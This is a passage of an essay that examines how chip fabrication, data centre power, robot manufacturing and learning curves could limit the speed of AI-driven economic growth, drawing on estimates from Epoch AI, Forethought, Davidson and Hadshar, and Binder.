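Money alone can't end these shortages quickly. Memory makers and TSMC lack cleanroom space, so they must construct new buildings before they can install more equipment. In *台积电法说会*, an account of TSMC's October earnings call, Zhang (2026) reports that a 3-nanometre plant TSMC had just added to its plans should start volume production in the first half of 2028. Zhang also reports that the second Arizona plant is already built, but that TSMC is still installing its equipment and doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027.

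Chip makers also have reason to be cautious, because a plant ordered during a shortage may open after the shortage has ended. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises this risk of overcapacity. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines, which would shift much of the risk to those customers.

### Data centres, electricity and money

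Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million NVIDIA H100s. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach the equivalent of about 39 million H100s in January 2027. These figures count deliveries, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that delivered chips may wait before they come online, so fewer may be running at any given time.

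The chips in the January count would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load. Servers, networks and cooling roughly double a data centre's power use, which brings the total to about 20 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that chips' computation per watt doubles about every 2.7 years. Total computing capacity is growing faster, multiplying by 2.6 each year, so demand for electricity still doubles yearly.

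Data centre builders have kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, and by Epoch AI's count it rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025. Two years is much longer than it takes to copy a file, but it is about as long as it takes to build and equip a chip plant, so data centres need not be the slower of the two to build.

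The amount of computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown, though these may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The slowdown since 2023 matters for takeoff because most paths to explosive growth in economic models require the supply of compute to accelerate.

Even the present pace, with AI computation growing 2.6-fold a year, will be hard to keep up for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts spending on AI infrastructure at nearly $1 trillion a year. Computation per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, so keeping up that pace means nearly doubling spending each year. After three years, spending would reach about $7.6 trillion a year, more than 6 per cent of today's world output. Companies could pay that only if AI were already earning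 trillions. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but in June 2026 it projected that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

### Hardware has its own learning curves

A new copy of a model starts with all of the model's skill, but factories still need production experience to make its hardware at lower cost. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) collects estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. If that number is n, each doubling multiplies costs by 2^(−1/n), which is the slope of the learning curve.

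| Industry | Doublings of production that halve cost | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 50 to 76% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 71 to 87% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 71 to 93% |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 50 to 93% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The figure for robots comes from an investment firm that doesn't publish its raw data, so it deserves little weight. Researchers commonly estimate that solar panels and lithium-ion battery cells have each become about 20 per cent cheaper with every doubling of cumulative production, the same rate Wright found for airframe labour.

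AI chips are close to that too. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and cumulative production doubles every nine months, cumulative production doubles 3.3 times while the cost of computation halves, which gives a slope of 81 per cent. The match is rough because the trend in computation per dollar goes back to a period when production grew more slowly. Much of the improvement also came from design research that companies could have done without making more chips.

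Copying skills could help manufacturers learn faster, because a thousand AI engineers could each study a different production line and pool their findings. But a line produces data only as fast as it runs, and a wafer spends months in the factory before anyone knows how many of its chips work.

### Why Intel copies whole factories

Making an advanced chip can take about a thousand steps, and a mistake at any of them may ruin the chip. If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the chips work. Suppose a second plant follows the same recipe, but each step succeeds only 99.9 per cent of the time. That difference is too small to notice by watching a single step, but it means only 37 per cent of the second plant's chips work.

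This is why a written recipe is not enough to move a process between plants, even inside one company. Engineers at a receiving plant used to choose newer machines or improve individual steps. Each change might be sensible alone, but together they could lower yields in ways that took months to trace. Intel's "Copy Exactly!" rule forbids such changes unless an exact match is physically impossible or a change has an overwhelming advantage. Engineers first match inputs such as the purity and pressure of gases. They then check that each machine gives the same results as its counterpart at the original plant, and that the finished chips have the same yield and reliability. Later improvements are made at all the plants at the same time.

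The rule prevents a new plant from using better equipment or making local improvements. Intel accepts this drawback because its engineers don't know which details matter. An AI model trained on their records could not identify an important detail that nobody had measured. But it could compare sensor readings from two plants far more thoroughly than people do, and might find that many details are safe to change.

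Costs also differ between the same company's plants. TSMC told investors in October that production still costs more at its overseas plants than in Taiwan, and that these plants would reduce its profit margins for several years. Higher wages and building costs may explain more of the difference than a lack of know-how.

### Robotaxis: one driver, many cars

Robotaxis show how a copied skill spreads when each copy needs a machine. Every car in a company's fleet can run the same driving software, and an update carries both improvements and mistakes to all of them. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses.

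Waymo added cars and cities much more slowly. It opened its driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, San Francisco in June 2024, Los Angeles in November 2024, Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June 2025. By its own count, it had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 and 2,500 that November.

| Area | Waymo cars, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 1,000 |
| Los Angeles | 700 |
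| Phoenix | 500 |
| Austin | 200 |
| Atlanta | 100 |

These counts are a year old, and the fleet has probably grown since. Between May and November 2025 it grew fast enough to double every eight months, nearly the same pace as new AI computing capacity. At that rate, 2,500 cars would become a million in just under six years, compared with the roughly 280 million vehicles registered in the United States.

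Each new city also requires work that Waymo can't copy from the last one. Staff map the streets and test the cars, and the company needs depots to charge, clean and repair them. It also has to satisfy local authorities. In California it needs permits from two state agencies, and airports decide separately whether to let it in. In August 2025, New York City allowed it to test up to eight cars, with a trained specialist behind the wheel of each.

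The gaps between openings nevertheless shrank from 44 months to five, four and three. This suggests that much of what Waymo learned in one city carried over to the next, including how to test, run a depot and deal with regulators. The first gap was long partly because the software that drove in Phoenix in 2020 was not yet good enough for San Francisco, so hardware and permits don't account for all of it. Even after the software was good enough, the fleet took six months to grow by about two-thirds, while copying the software into every car would have taken minutes.

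### How fast factories could build robots

A robot that could do most manual work would face the same problem on a larger scale. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of industrial robot arms was much larger, at 570,000 a year, but was doubling only every eight years.

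Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027 and money were no obstacle. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though a carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry gets any. Cameras, batteries and bearings would not run short.

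They conclude that manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced three people on eight-hour shifts, a year's output of 10 million would add the equivalent of 30 million workers, less than 1 per cent of the world's labour force.

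Past emergencies support estimates of this size. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War demand shock and 2.8-fold a year after it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite enormous government spending. But Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build robots.

### Hardware that helps to build hardware

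AI could also speed up production of its own hardware by designing better chips and directing robots that build more of them. Forethought puts the odds that each feedback loop would accelerate by itself at 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. For each estimate, it assumes that AI has fully automated the relevant work and that regulation and other human choices don't slow it down.

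The odds depend on r, Eth and Davidson's measure of returns, which Forethought puts at around one for software. For chip technology, Forethought starts with an estimate of about 5, based on past data and all research inputs. Thinking makes up perhaps 60 per cent of those inputs, so counting it alone reduces r to 3. Better chips also let developers train more capable models, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers it to about 4 because discoveries get harder, and further because some experts think chips are approaching physical limits. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is at least one even without better technology, unless raw materials become much harder to extract.

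Forethought adds up the values of r for loops that work together, so two loops that would each die out alone may accelerate in combination. It estimates about a 75 per cent chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined, and about 90 per cent for all three loops.

But the loops most likely to accelerate are also slow to start, and we can't tell from an r above one how long the first doubling will take. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says software has the shortest delays, because developers only have to train a new model, and chip production has the longest, because it requires new plants.

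Davidson and Hadshar estimate the time for that first doubling of robots in two ways. The first uses American manufacturers, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment were worth. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second considers a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, which would pay for itself in five months. The cost of new factories stretches this to between one and two years, though cheap AI engineers might shorten it again. Their main estimate is about a year, although one appendix ends with "a few years". The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years.

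They also expect the growth rate of robots to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times, because experience makes robots cheaper to build. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase would then take.

| Robot doublings before the growth rate doubles | First doubling takes 1 year | First doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years | 8.7 years |
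| 5 | 5.8 years | 11.6 years |
| Growth rate never rises | 10 years | 20 years |

The learning curve therefore matters more than a one-year error in the first doubling time. If robot production improves with experience as solar panel production has, the middle row is closest. Davidson and Hadshar think the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or days, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days. But making robots, unlike breeding fruit flies, requires chip plants, and every machine in the production chain would have to speed up together.

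Before any of this, copies could use cameras and earphones to direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving to manual jobs. The threefold gain looks high. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, Syverson's figures imply that an American plant two standard deviations above its industry's average is only about 1.6 times as productive as the mean. Replacing the threefold gain with 1.6 lowers the total to a little over sixfold, which is still a very large gain.

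### Could a whole economy double every year?

Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses government data to estimate how fast an economy of machines could grow. He starts with input-output tables, which record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, and adds data on the equipment each one uses. He then replaces human workers with robots and chips and looks for the mix of industries that lets every input grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. He estimates that output would double roughly once a year with 2017 production methods and no new inventions, or every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output.

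That speed assumes an economy that already has the right machines. If growth starts from today's industry, Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then two more to double again. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* he calculates that total output would double in about twelve years even if people invested only 0.1 per cent of GDP in the automated sector. With a higher rate of investment, it would take about five. The difference is small because the automated sector grows so fast that starting with a larger one saves only a few doublings.

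Construction time slows this growth less than one might expect, because builders can start bigger projects before they need them. Suppose that an economy would double every year if new plants started work at once. If they start τ years after builders commit the resources, the growth rate g solves

g = 0.69 × e^(−gτ).

Output doubles every 1.6 years with a one-year delay, every 2.0 years with a two-year delay, and every 2.4 years with a three-year delay. These figures assume that investors commit resources years ahead because they expect enormous demand, which memory makers have been reluctant to do.

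Raw materials are a weaker limit in Binder's account. Mining makes up about 1 per cent of output, so a tenfold rise in its costs would take up roughly a tenth of output. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, though buyers would use less as prices rose. In the short run, a shortage of a single part, such as reducers, could hold up robot production until suppliers expanded.

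Binder expects cheap oil to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would damage the climate. He calculates that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

The effect of regulation is harder to quantify. Binder argues that rules can delay an industrial explosion but hardly stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that refused. The chip supply chain gives governments more leverage than he suggests, since a few companies make nearly all the advanced logic chips, memory chips and lithography machines. American export controls closed most of the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's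 largest. But Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power.

A broader criticism, made in a comment posted with *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, is that Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but very little about how likely it is. Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work and, through robots, all the physical work too, though he allows for some exceptions. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. The larger uncertainty is whether robots will be able to do the other 19 tasks.
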